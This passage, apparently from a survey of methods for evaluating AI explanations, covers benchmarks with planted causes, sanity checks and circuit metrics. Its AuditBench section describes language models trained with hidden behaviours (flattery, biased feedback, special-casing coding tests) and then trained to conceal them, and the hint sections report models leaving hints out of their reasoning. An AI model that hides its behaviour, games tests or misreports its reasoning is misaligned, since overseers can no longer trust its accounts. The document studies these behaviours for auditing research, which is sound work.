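The language model without tools had the lowest accuracy despite almost perfect ratings for fluency and relevance (0.99 and 0.98), so plausibility again did not indicate faithfulness.

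To check whether FAX won only because it writes a second version of its explanation, Kim and colleagues had the language model reconsider the same drafts in general terms, without testing anything. These versions scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX scored 0.40 in that comparison and did better than the reconsidered drafts in 34 of 41 scenarios.

The FAX explanations in this comparison had already scored 0.46 before, and their score fell by 0.06 only because the evaluator wrote new hypotheses. The four alternatives scored between 0.14 and 0.20. The differences among them are no larger than that drop, so the benchmark doesn't establish which of them is best.

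### Errors of the evaluator

Kim and colleagues list three ways the evaluator can distort the score. The edited state may be too difficult for the evaluator to reason about, so it derives the wrong prediction from a good explanation. The edit may be invalid or incomplete. The evaluator may also rely on its own ideas about the game instead of on the explanation.

FAX also came first with a second evaluator, Qwen3-8B, but its score dropped from 0.46 to 0.28 and the order of the other methods changed. Agreement between the two evaluators was moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Both evaluators come from the same model family, so they may share some errors. No human subjects tried to predict the policies from the explanations. Kim and colleagues recommend using the accuracy only to compare methods under the same evaluator. It doesn't measure the share of an explanation's statements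 that are true.

Each explanation also gets its own tests, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may lead to easier hypotheses than one that describes a whole strategy. To expose this, Kim and colleagues report a separate rating of informativeness, but the rating comes from a language model that is told the explanation's correctness doesn't matter, so it measures how useful the explanation seems. They also suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations, which would be a better remedy.

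This problem may favour FAX. FAX tests its claims by editing game states, and the benchmark tests explanations the same way. A FAX explanation can therefore include what the policy did after a certain edit, and the evaluator may turn that result into a hypothesis that is bound to succeed. When Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on tabular data, they gave hypotheses that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of the normal weight. They don't mention such a rule for the game. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare FAX with a method that could query the policy equally often without testing particular claims, so some of FAX's lead may come from having more information.

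The tabular test covered classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. A prediction counts as correct if an edit moves the classifier's probability in the direction that the explanation implies, so random explanations would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of all methods and ahead of FAX at 0.70, although it had never queried the classifiers. Both the language model and the diabetes classifier had learned that high blood sugar suggests diabetes.

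Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset, such as blood sugar, and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or 0.68 according to its text. Both figures are still well above 0.5. An explanation written without access to the model is therefore a useful baseline for news summaries and medical advice too, because a score that this baseline can reach is not evidence that an explanation describes the model.

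## Building tests in which the right explanation is known

In the tests so far, the evaluator has to infer from a model's behaviour what a correct explanation would contain. An evaluator can instead plant a cause and check whether the explanation method finds it. Suppose a developer writes artificial film reviews in which every positive review contains "but" and no negative one does, distributes the other words at random, and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier labels new reviews correctly, it must be using "but", because no other word carries information about the label. An explanation that gives the most weight to another word is wrong, and the evaluator can tell without a predictor or judge model.

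The cause can be in the training data, the model or the prompt. In each case, the evaluator also has to show that it affected the output.

### Features planted in the data

Artificial data are rarely as clean as those reviews. Suppose a developer generates loan applications in which only income determines the label, but income is correlated with postcode, as in the earlier examples. A model may learn to use postcode instead. An explanation that names postcode would then be correct, but an evaluator who judges it by how the labels were generated would mark it wrong.

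Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for attributions on tabular data, criticise earlier artificial datasets for this reason. Their own generator, SynthGauss, tries to rule the problem out:

1. Create well-separated clusters of data points, by default ten clusters with 20 features. Within a cluster, the features are independent of each other.
2. For each cluster, choose at random which features matter. Each feature has a 25% chance.
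3. Give the features random weights between −1 and 1, and compute each point's label from the weighted features that matter in its cluster.

The chosen features are the correct explanation for every point in the cluster. Because the features are independent, none can serve as a proxy for another, the way postcode can for income.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that the most accurate model possible will use the features in the key. They argue that if it ranked them differently, a model with the right ranking would be more accurate, which is a contradiction. But the proof covers only the most accurate model, and a real one may be less accurate. On the artificial data, their neural network was right 90.32% of the time and their logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, 81.76%. The logistic regression has one set of weights for all the data, so it can't follow ten different sets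 of features.

For the published comparison, they used a different key, the coefficients of the logistic regression itself. These certainly determine the model's output. The table shows how well each method's top features matched the key's on the artificial data, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 |
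| LIME | 0.822 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.555 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.544 |
| Random | 0.155 |

The perfect scores mean very little. The gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients, all multiplied by the same number, so the gradient can hardly fail the test.

The low scores are no more informative. Suppose the coefficients are 2 for income and 1 for debt, and an applicant has an income of 0.1 and a debt of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient ranks income first, because a small change in income would affect the output more. Gradient × Input multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value, which gives 0.2 for income and 0.9 for debt, so it ranks debt first. Both rankings are true of the model, but they measure different things, and only one matches the answer key.

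### Parts whose effect the evaluator can measure

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, determine the right explanation by testing the trained model instead of relying on how the data were generated. They rendered 50,500 pictures of birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To find out how much the beak matters to a classifier, the evaluator renders a bird again without its beak and measures how far the classifier's score for that bird's species falls.

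This removal test avoids the damaged-input problem. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles the pictures the classifier was trained on. Removing a part also leaves no grey patch, because the renderer fills in the background behind it.

The evaluator scores a heat map by adding up its values within each part, ranking the parts by these totals, and comparing that ranking with the ranking by measured drop. The score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation. A useless heat map gets about 0.5, and one whose only error is to swap two parts next to each other in the ranking gets 0.95.

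Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods, and all did poorly on this score. The methods tended to find the important areas of the picture but could not reliably order them by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed from one classifier to another, so a test on a single classifier can't show which method is best.

The known parts also allow tests of explanations other than heat maps. ProtoPNet, a classifier that explains itself, marks a patch of the new picture and shows a patch from a training picture that supposedly looks similar. The two patches had a bird part in common in only 510 of 1,000 such pairs. In about a quarter of cases, the patch in the new picture didn't touch any of the bird's parts.

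Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the key has a weakness, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately. If two parts can each make up for the loss of the other, as in Shanklin and colleagues' small model, both would look unimportant. The classifier was trained on birds with missing parts, so it has probably learned many such substitutions.

### From birds to tables and time series

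Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black silhouettes and dropped three species that looked the same as others without their colours. They then converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along its outline. Removing the wings changes the corresponding part of the series. For tabular data, they used three features with values in steps of 0.01. The importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when the feature's value drops by one step.

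The table shows the overlap between each method's attributions and the key, where 1 is perfect. A dash means the method wasn't tested on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

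The key probably also guarantees the gradient's 0.980. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and a step of 0.01 is tiny. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving each feature from zero to its actual value, so it had little chance of matching.

On the silhouettes, the best method depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap of all the methods, but it came first, with 0.932, on a second measure, which tests whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. The gradient was at chance level (0.500) on that measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background. LIME therefore finds the bird but can't show which part of it mattered.

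The time-series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't consider this a problem, and they are right in principle, since the key records what the model does, not what it should do. The removals are a more serious concern, because cutting the wings out of an outline also changes its length, which shifts all the later points in the series. Part of the measured effect could come from that shift.

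### Why human rationales aren't an answer key

ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also contains passages that people marked as evidence for the correct label. These passages are an appealing answer key because they come from real text, so nobody has to invent data.

But the passages that annotators mark record people's reasons, which may differ from the model's. If a classifier uses only the word "but" and an annotator has marked "the acting is superb", the correct explanation scores zero, while a false one that repeats the annotator's choice scores 100%. Comparing explanations with these passages therefore measures plausibility.

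Human rationales could serve as an answer key only if the evaluator showed that the model relied on the passages people marked. Showing this would require a removal test, which has the problems described earlier.

### Mechanisms built into a model

Some explanation methods describe the steps inside a model instead of the parts of its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A typical explanation is a circuit, a small set of the model's components that together carry out a task. To test such an explanation, the evaluator needs a model whose circuit is known.

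*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A program might sort a list or count how often each token occurs. Because the weights come from the program instead of training, every component has a known function. But the resulting transformer keeps each variable of the program separate, while trained models usually spread information over many components and use the same component for several purposes.

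In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test models more like natural ones. They train a transformer to follow a given program. Suppose the program adds two numbers and then checks whether the sum is above 10. For 3 and 4 the answer is "no", and for 6 and 8 it is "yes". During training, they copy the activity of the component assigned to the sum from the run on 6 and 8 into the run on 3 and 4. They penalise the model unless its answer changes to "yes", as the program's would. They also penalise it if components without an assigned job affect the answer. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and the circuit is still known. The evaluator can then count how many of the circuit's components a method finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

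In both cases the programs are tiny compared with what a language model does when it writes a summary. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), mostly uses ordinary language models on simple tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. This is more realistic, but the correct circuit is no longer known, so MIB has to score a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Such scores can rank circuits wrongly, as the next section describes.

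A second part of MIB tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside the model, such as the position of the correct option in a list. The evaluator takes the activity that the method identified as the variable, copies it from one run into another, and checks whether the answer changes as expected. Methods trained to find the specific variable did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can label, did no better than the raw activity. But the researchers chose the variables by thinking about how the task could be solved, and a model might solve it without them.

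### Language models with a hidden behaviour

In large language models, it is easier to plant a behaviour than a circuit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version flatters its users, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. An explanation method passes if it helps an investigator discover the behaviour.

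Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. Either way, many models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. One method used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

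They also checked that each model had learned its planted behaviour. For each model, they generated 50 situations that should bring out the behaviour, and another language model rated the responses. Every trained model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Without this check, the benchmark would have the same fault as the artificial loan data.

The investigator is a language model too, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the hidden-behaviour model, using at most one extra tool, and then names ten possible behaviours. A run succeeds if a judge model finds the planted behaviour among the ten. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

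| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the model's text. Tools that read or change its internal activity gave smaller gains, and only on the models easiest to investigate. Steering models towards honesty did harm partly because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

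A tool can score low even when it gives useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't use it well. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the investigator, much as the gain in a prediction test depends on the predictor.

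The success rates are also easier to compare with each other than to interpret alone. With ten guesses, an investigator that listed common chatbot faults would sometimes name flattery without having learned anything about the model. A useful baseline would be the success rate of ten guesses made before the investigator sees the model. The rates can also understate what an investigator learned, because Llama had quirks before the training, and an investigator that correctly reports one of them gets no credit.

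AuditBench provides less information about mechanisms than a compiled transformer does. For a flattering model, the known answer is "it flatters its users", which describes what the model does but not how. AuditBench is also of little use for testing explanations of single outputs. A method could reveal that a model is biased against AI regulation but not whether that bias affected a particular summary.

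### Pictures planted in an image generator

For an image generator, an explanation might name the training pictures that most influenced an output. Nobody knows the right answer for a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, therefore built a test in which some of the influential pictures are known. They fine-tuned an existing generator on a chosen picture, or a small set of pictures, of an object or a style, then used it to generate new images. The evaluator mixes the chosen pictures with many others and checks how high the attribution method ranks them.

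This is one of the few tests with a known answer in which the output is freely generated, and it doesn't require comparing two outputs or judging whether an image is good. But the known answer is incomplete, because the fine-tuned generator still draws on the pictures it was trained on earlier, and the answer includes none of them. A picture used for fine-tuning also has far more influence than it would have had as one of millions of training pictures.

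A method can also find the planted picture without measuring influence. If the generator was fine-tuned on a photo of a red teapot, its new images will contain similar teapots, and a search for the most similar photo will probably find that photo. To separate similarity from influence, the evaluator could add a second photo of the same teapot, one not used in fine-tuning, to the photos being ranked. A method that measures influence should rank the first photo higher.

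### Hints planted in the prompt

The cheapest place to plant a cause is the prompt, and this suits self-explanations. The evaluator adds a hint that changes the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random.
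3. Ask again, with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" in front of the question.
4. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
5. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of switches in which the model mentions the hint. Step 4 serves the same purpose as the behaviour check in AuditBench, because a hint that the model ignored didn't cause its answer.

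A switch is imperfect evidence that the hint influenced the model, though, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions with four options each. If it changes 10% of its answers whenever it is asked again, and is equally likely to change to any of the other three options, about 33 of those switches would have happened anyway. Even if its explanations were always accurate, they would cite the hint in at most 167 of the 200 cases, about 83%. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would show which switches the hint caused.

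Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this kind of test on three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models described the influence of hints much more reliably than all the models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans suggest that the difference may be partly due to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and a further experiment gave this idea some support.

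Their conclusion is limited because, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out, they tested only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, and only on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in the data that accompany a question. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The two studies are compatible, since reasoning models can mention hints much more often than other models do and still leave them out most of the time.

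### What a missing hint means

An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". For example, a hint may lead a model to consider option C, find a good argument for it, and answer C. The argument may have produced the answer, even though the model would not have looked for it without the hint. The omission is still serious for someone who wants to know whether outside opinions sway the model.

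Researchers can also test the argument by planting a mistake in the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted errors. If a model gives the same answer after an error in a decisive step, it probably wasn't using that step. This test checks whether the reasoning affects the answer, while the hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves anything out, so the two can give different results for the same text.

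A model could also pass every hint test by listing everything in its prompt as an influence. The evaluator can catch this by checking the questions on which the hint didn't change the answer. If the model's explanations cite the professor as an influence there too, they are little help in identifying which answers the hint changed.

### When models stop following hints

Mayne and colleagues count hint tests among those with a vanishing signal. The hint test depends on step 4 because it can score only the answers that the hint changed. If a better model changes its answer on just 20 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the result is 50%, but the margin of error runs from roughly 28% to 72%.

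More questions would reduce the margin, but a strong model's score still wouldn't be comparable to a weaker model's, even if the evaluator used the same questions and hints for both. The few questions on which the strong model still follows a hint are probably those where it was unsure of the answer. Its score describes these unusual cases, while the weaker model's score covers a much wider range of questions.

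Evaluators can switch to normalized simulatability gain or look for influences that strong models still respond to. Unlike a crude hint such as a professor's opinion, the order of the options can change an answer without looking like a trick, as in Karvonen and colleagues' example with the television shows.

### Are planted causes too simple?

A common objection to all these tests is that natural causes are messier than planted ones. An invented bird has five parts and a compiled program has a few steps, but a model's summary of a news article may depend on thousands of small influences. Hesse and colleagues accept that their data don't fully represent the real world, as do Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

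Hesse and colleagues reply that the birds are useful as long as explanation methods struggle even with them. If a method can't tell which of five parts mattered to a classifier, nobody should trust it on a photograph of a street without further evidence. Some of the simplicity is also harmless. They had tried photographs as backgrounds and more realistic textures, and the results hardly changed because the classifiers learned to ignore both.

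The reply is good only when the method itself is at fault. Gradient × Input failed on the logistic regression because the answer key was for a different question, and some tools failed in AuditBench because the investigator didn't use them properly. An artificial case can also be harder than a natural one in some respects. For instance, few ordinary models have been trained specifically to hide a behaviour. Before ruling a method out, the evaluator should check that the key matches the question the method is meant to answer.

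Success on a simple case is weaker evidence, because it may not carry over to harder cases. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper model found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and had the milder training against confession. Other models had the same 14 behaviours but had learned them from conversations and had the stricter training. On these, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the investigator less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble.

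## Checking a benchmark before trusting its scores

A benchmark scores any explanation, even a worthless one. An evaluator can check the benchmark by running it on explanations whose quality is already known, and then changing its settings and inputs to see whether the results hold.

### Random explanations

A random explanation shows what score a method can get without any information about the model. To make one, the evaluator can shuffle an attribution's importance scores among the words or pixels, or replace a rationale with the same number of randomly chosen words. Real explanations should score clearly better than random ones.

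Soft sufficiency failed this check in Huang and Chan's experiment, mainly because the random attributions kept more of the input than most real ones. The random explanation therefore has to keep the same amount of the input as the real one. Shuffling a method's own scores ensures this.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea to circuits, the components behind a particular behaviour. Their software, CircuitKIT, compares a circuit with random circuits of equal size and calculates

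z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

If a circuit scores 0.80 and the random circuits average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, z is 5, and the score is very unlikely to be luck. With a standard deviation of 0.40, z would be only 1.25, and roughly one random circuit in ten would do as well. CircuitKIT also compares the circuit with another baseline that ignores the behaviour in question, a circuit made of the components with the largest weights.

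If real attributions don't reliably beat random ones, either the metric or the attributions could be bad. In Zhao and Aletras's experiment, real attributions beat random ones only about half the time, and nobody could tell which was bad. Beating random attributions doesn't prove much either. A heat map that marks the middle of every photograph will probably beat a random one, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

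### A model with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check that would catch that heat map. The evaluator replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and explains the same input again. The randomised model has learned nothing, so if the explanation hardly changes, it wasn't showing what the trained model had learned. A second version trains a model on shuffled labels.

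Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation and the related method Deconvnet fail the check on random weights. Both methods alter the rules for passing gradients back through the network. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass, and Grad-CAM partly passes. Sarpong and Commey caution that each result applies to one implementation on one dataset, not to the method's formula.

They also call the check necessary but not sufficient. An explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the weights do. The gradient, for example, passes the check but did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

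The check was designed for explanation methods, but it can also expose a bad benchmark. The evaluator scores the randomised model's explanations as if they described the trained model. If these explanations score well, the benchmark rewards something that doesn't come from the model's training, such as the outlines of objects.

A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so self-explanations need a different baseline. Mayne and colleagues used explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and Kim and colleagues used explanations written without access to the model. Both baselines were much harder to beat than gibberish would have been.

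### A better explanation against a worse one

Testing a benchmark on worthless explanations doesn't show whether it can rank two competent ones correctly. That requires a pair whose correct order is known. Zheng and colleagues made such pairs by adding noise to attributions. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and found that a standard faithfulness score often ranked the worse circuit higher.

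To score a circuit, an evaluator runs the network but replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit. The closer the resulting probabilities are to the intact model's, the higher the score. Geng and colleagues measured closeness by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They tried three kinds of replacement: signals from a different prompt (resampling), the average signal over many prompts (mean), and zeros.

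The better circuit in each pair was the one that did better on a separate test of 100 new prompts. In most tasks, this test measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. The test always used resampling. A pair counted as misranked if the better circuit had the lower faithfulness score.

The study covered 14 tasks. For four of them, earlier researchers had worked out circuits in ordinary language models. The other ten came from InterpBench, whose models have known circuits built in. Geng and colleagues swapped some of each circuit's parts for others, from a single part up to 75% of them, and compared the resulting circuits with each other. They also compared circuits found by four search algorithms. Every pair had circuits of equal size, so neither could win by keeping more of the network. The table shows the share of pairs that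 the score misranked:

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: naming the recipient in a sentence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited: completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited: completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited: completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by algorithms, ordinary language models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
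| Found by algorithms, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

On the year task with zeros, the score was no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half the pairs. Its mistakes were also large. When it misranked a pair, the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the separate test.

With resampling, most of the mistakes were small. Among the edited circuits from ordinary language models, only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs differed by five points or more, and the median difference was one point. With 100 prompts, chance may explain some of those misrankings. With zeros, 10,607 of 16,234 misranked pairs differed by at least five points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

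The separate test is an imperfect measure of which circuit is better. It uses resampling, which may make the resampling column look better than the other two. It also measures only whether a circuit gives the right answers, which it could do by a different method from the model's. The known circuits in InterpBench scored 97 to 100%, which supports the test, but the published circuit for code documentation reproduced only 34% of the model's answers.

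Using several scores would not have solved the problem. Geng and colleagues also tried two other formulas, based on the gap between correct and incorrect answers. All three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that algorithms had found in ordinary language models.

They blame "context distortion", in which the parts inside the circuit have to work under unfamiliar conditions because the signals they receive from outside it have been replaced. This is the damaged-input problem inside the network. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

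### Changing arbitrary settings

Researchers rarely have a strong reason to prefer zeros to averages, so a ranking that depends on this choice says little about the circuits. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of replacement method reversed the ranking of the algorithms that find circuits. CircuitKIT therefore reports six measures instead of one:

| Measure | What it checks |
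|---|---|
| Causal patching | Does the behaviour survive when signals from an altered prompt replace everything outside the circuit? |
| Ablation | Does it survive when zeros or averages replace everything outside? |
| Stability | Does the algorithm find the same circuit from a different sample of prompts? |
| Robustness | Does the patching score hold when the prompts are paraphrased or changed in other ways? |
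| Baseline comparison | Does the circuit beat random circuits and the largest weights? |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit also work on a related task? |

Causal patching and ablation use the same formula:

F = (circuit's result − result on the altered prompt) / (result on the original prompt − result on the altered prompt)

Suppose the result is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. If it is 3 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered prompt and 2 with only the circuit intact, F is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the circuit has recovered three quarters of the behaviour. A negative F means the result with only the circuit intact was worse than the full model's result on the altered prompt. If the two prompts give nearly the same result, the denominator is close to zero, and CircuitKIT marks the score as invalid.

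One measure of stability is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with ten components each and eight in common score 8/12, or about 0.67. High stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since an algorithm can make the same mistake every time.

The six measures can show that a ranking is fragile, but they don't determine which result to believe. They also give researchers more scores to choose from, so it is best to name the main score before running the experiment.

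Other benchmarks have arbitrary settings too. The evaluator can vary the replacement value and the share of the input removed in a removal test, and the predictor or judge model in a prediction test. The explanation method's own settings may need to be varied too. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier research in which Integrated Gradients, for the same model and input, gave most features the opposite sign when the starting point changed from zero to the average input. A benchmark that tests only one starting point doesn't measure how good the method is in general.

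### Sampling error

A difference between two scores may also come from the particular inputs in the benchmark. For a share p measured on n independent inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose predictions made from an explanation agree with the model on 80% of inputs. With 50 inputs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11, so the interval runs from about 69% to 91%. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 0.025, and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Using twenty times as many inputs makes the interval only about four and a half times narrower.

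Testing two methods on the same inputs measures the difference between them more precisely than testing each on its own set. Suppose method A scores 80% and method B 78%, each on a different 1,000 inputs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 5.6 percentage points, so B could be better. If both use the same 1,000 inputs, the difference depends only on the inputs where one method is right and the other wrong. If A alone is right on 50 and B alone on 30, the interval is 0.3 to 3.7 points, so A is probably better.

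For scores with no such simple formula, such as kappa, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the inputs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Geng and colleagues used a paired version, which keeps both circuits' results on each prompt together.

The formula assumes that results are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same explanation. Kim and colleagues' game benchmark has 41 scenarios with five predictions each. If all 205 predictions were independent, the margin for the best method's score of 0.46 would be about 0.07. If the five predictions in each scenario always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 0.15. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole scenarios instead of single predictions.

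Comparing many methods also produces false winners. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find a difference in 1.4 pairs on average. Bean and colleagues' review suggests that such checks are far from routine.

### When sound metrics disagree

Two metrics can pass all these checks and still contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues explain this by dividing a faithfulness metric into three choices:

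- the comparisons, which are the changed inputs on which the evaluator runs the model;
- the assessment rule, which determines what response counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one score.

They call the combination a faithfulness functional and write it as

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)]

where ω is a comparison, ℓ is the assessment rule, and A is the aggregation over all comparisons. They express eight published metrics in this form, including these four:

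| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large drop in the model's score | None, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small drop | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | A small squared gap between predicted and observed drops | Average |
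| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Predicted drops that rise and fall with observed ones | Correlation |

The scheme covers attributions and rationales for a single output of a fixed model. It leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model.

To prove that the metrics can disagree, Shanklin and colleagues use the four-feature model described earlier, in which the last two features can each make up for the loss of the other. They score three attributions of the same output. Here are the results, rescaled so that the model's full score is 1:

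| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Q | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| R | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Among P, Q and R, P scores best on infidelity, Q on sufficiency, and R on comprehensiveness, so any two of these metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. One example is enough to prove that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens with real models.

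Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics share a concept of faithfulness but test different claims. A rationale consisting of "but" and "superb" could mean that the classifier needs these words, or that these words alone would be enough for its prediction. An evaluator has to decide which claim to test based on how people will use the explanation.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

The case study is the notice that US law requires lenders to give when they refuse someone credit. The notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In 2025, the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this requirement to complex algorithms, but the legal requirement remains.

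Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for producing these notices. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, so they can ask whether the choices made in that version suit the purpose of the notices.

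One choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a very strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone who would only just be approved, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of approval. Suppose an applicant has six years of credit history and uses 80% of the available credit. Applicants who were only just approved also have six years but use 40%, while very strong ones have twenty years. Comparing the applicant with the very strong ones may make the short history look like the main reason for the refusal, even though others with the same history were approved.

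The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In the example, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points on a log-odds scale, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
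| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

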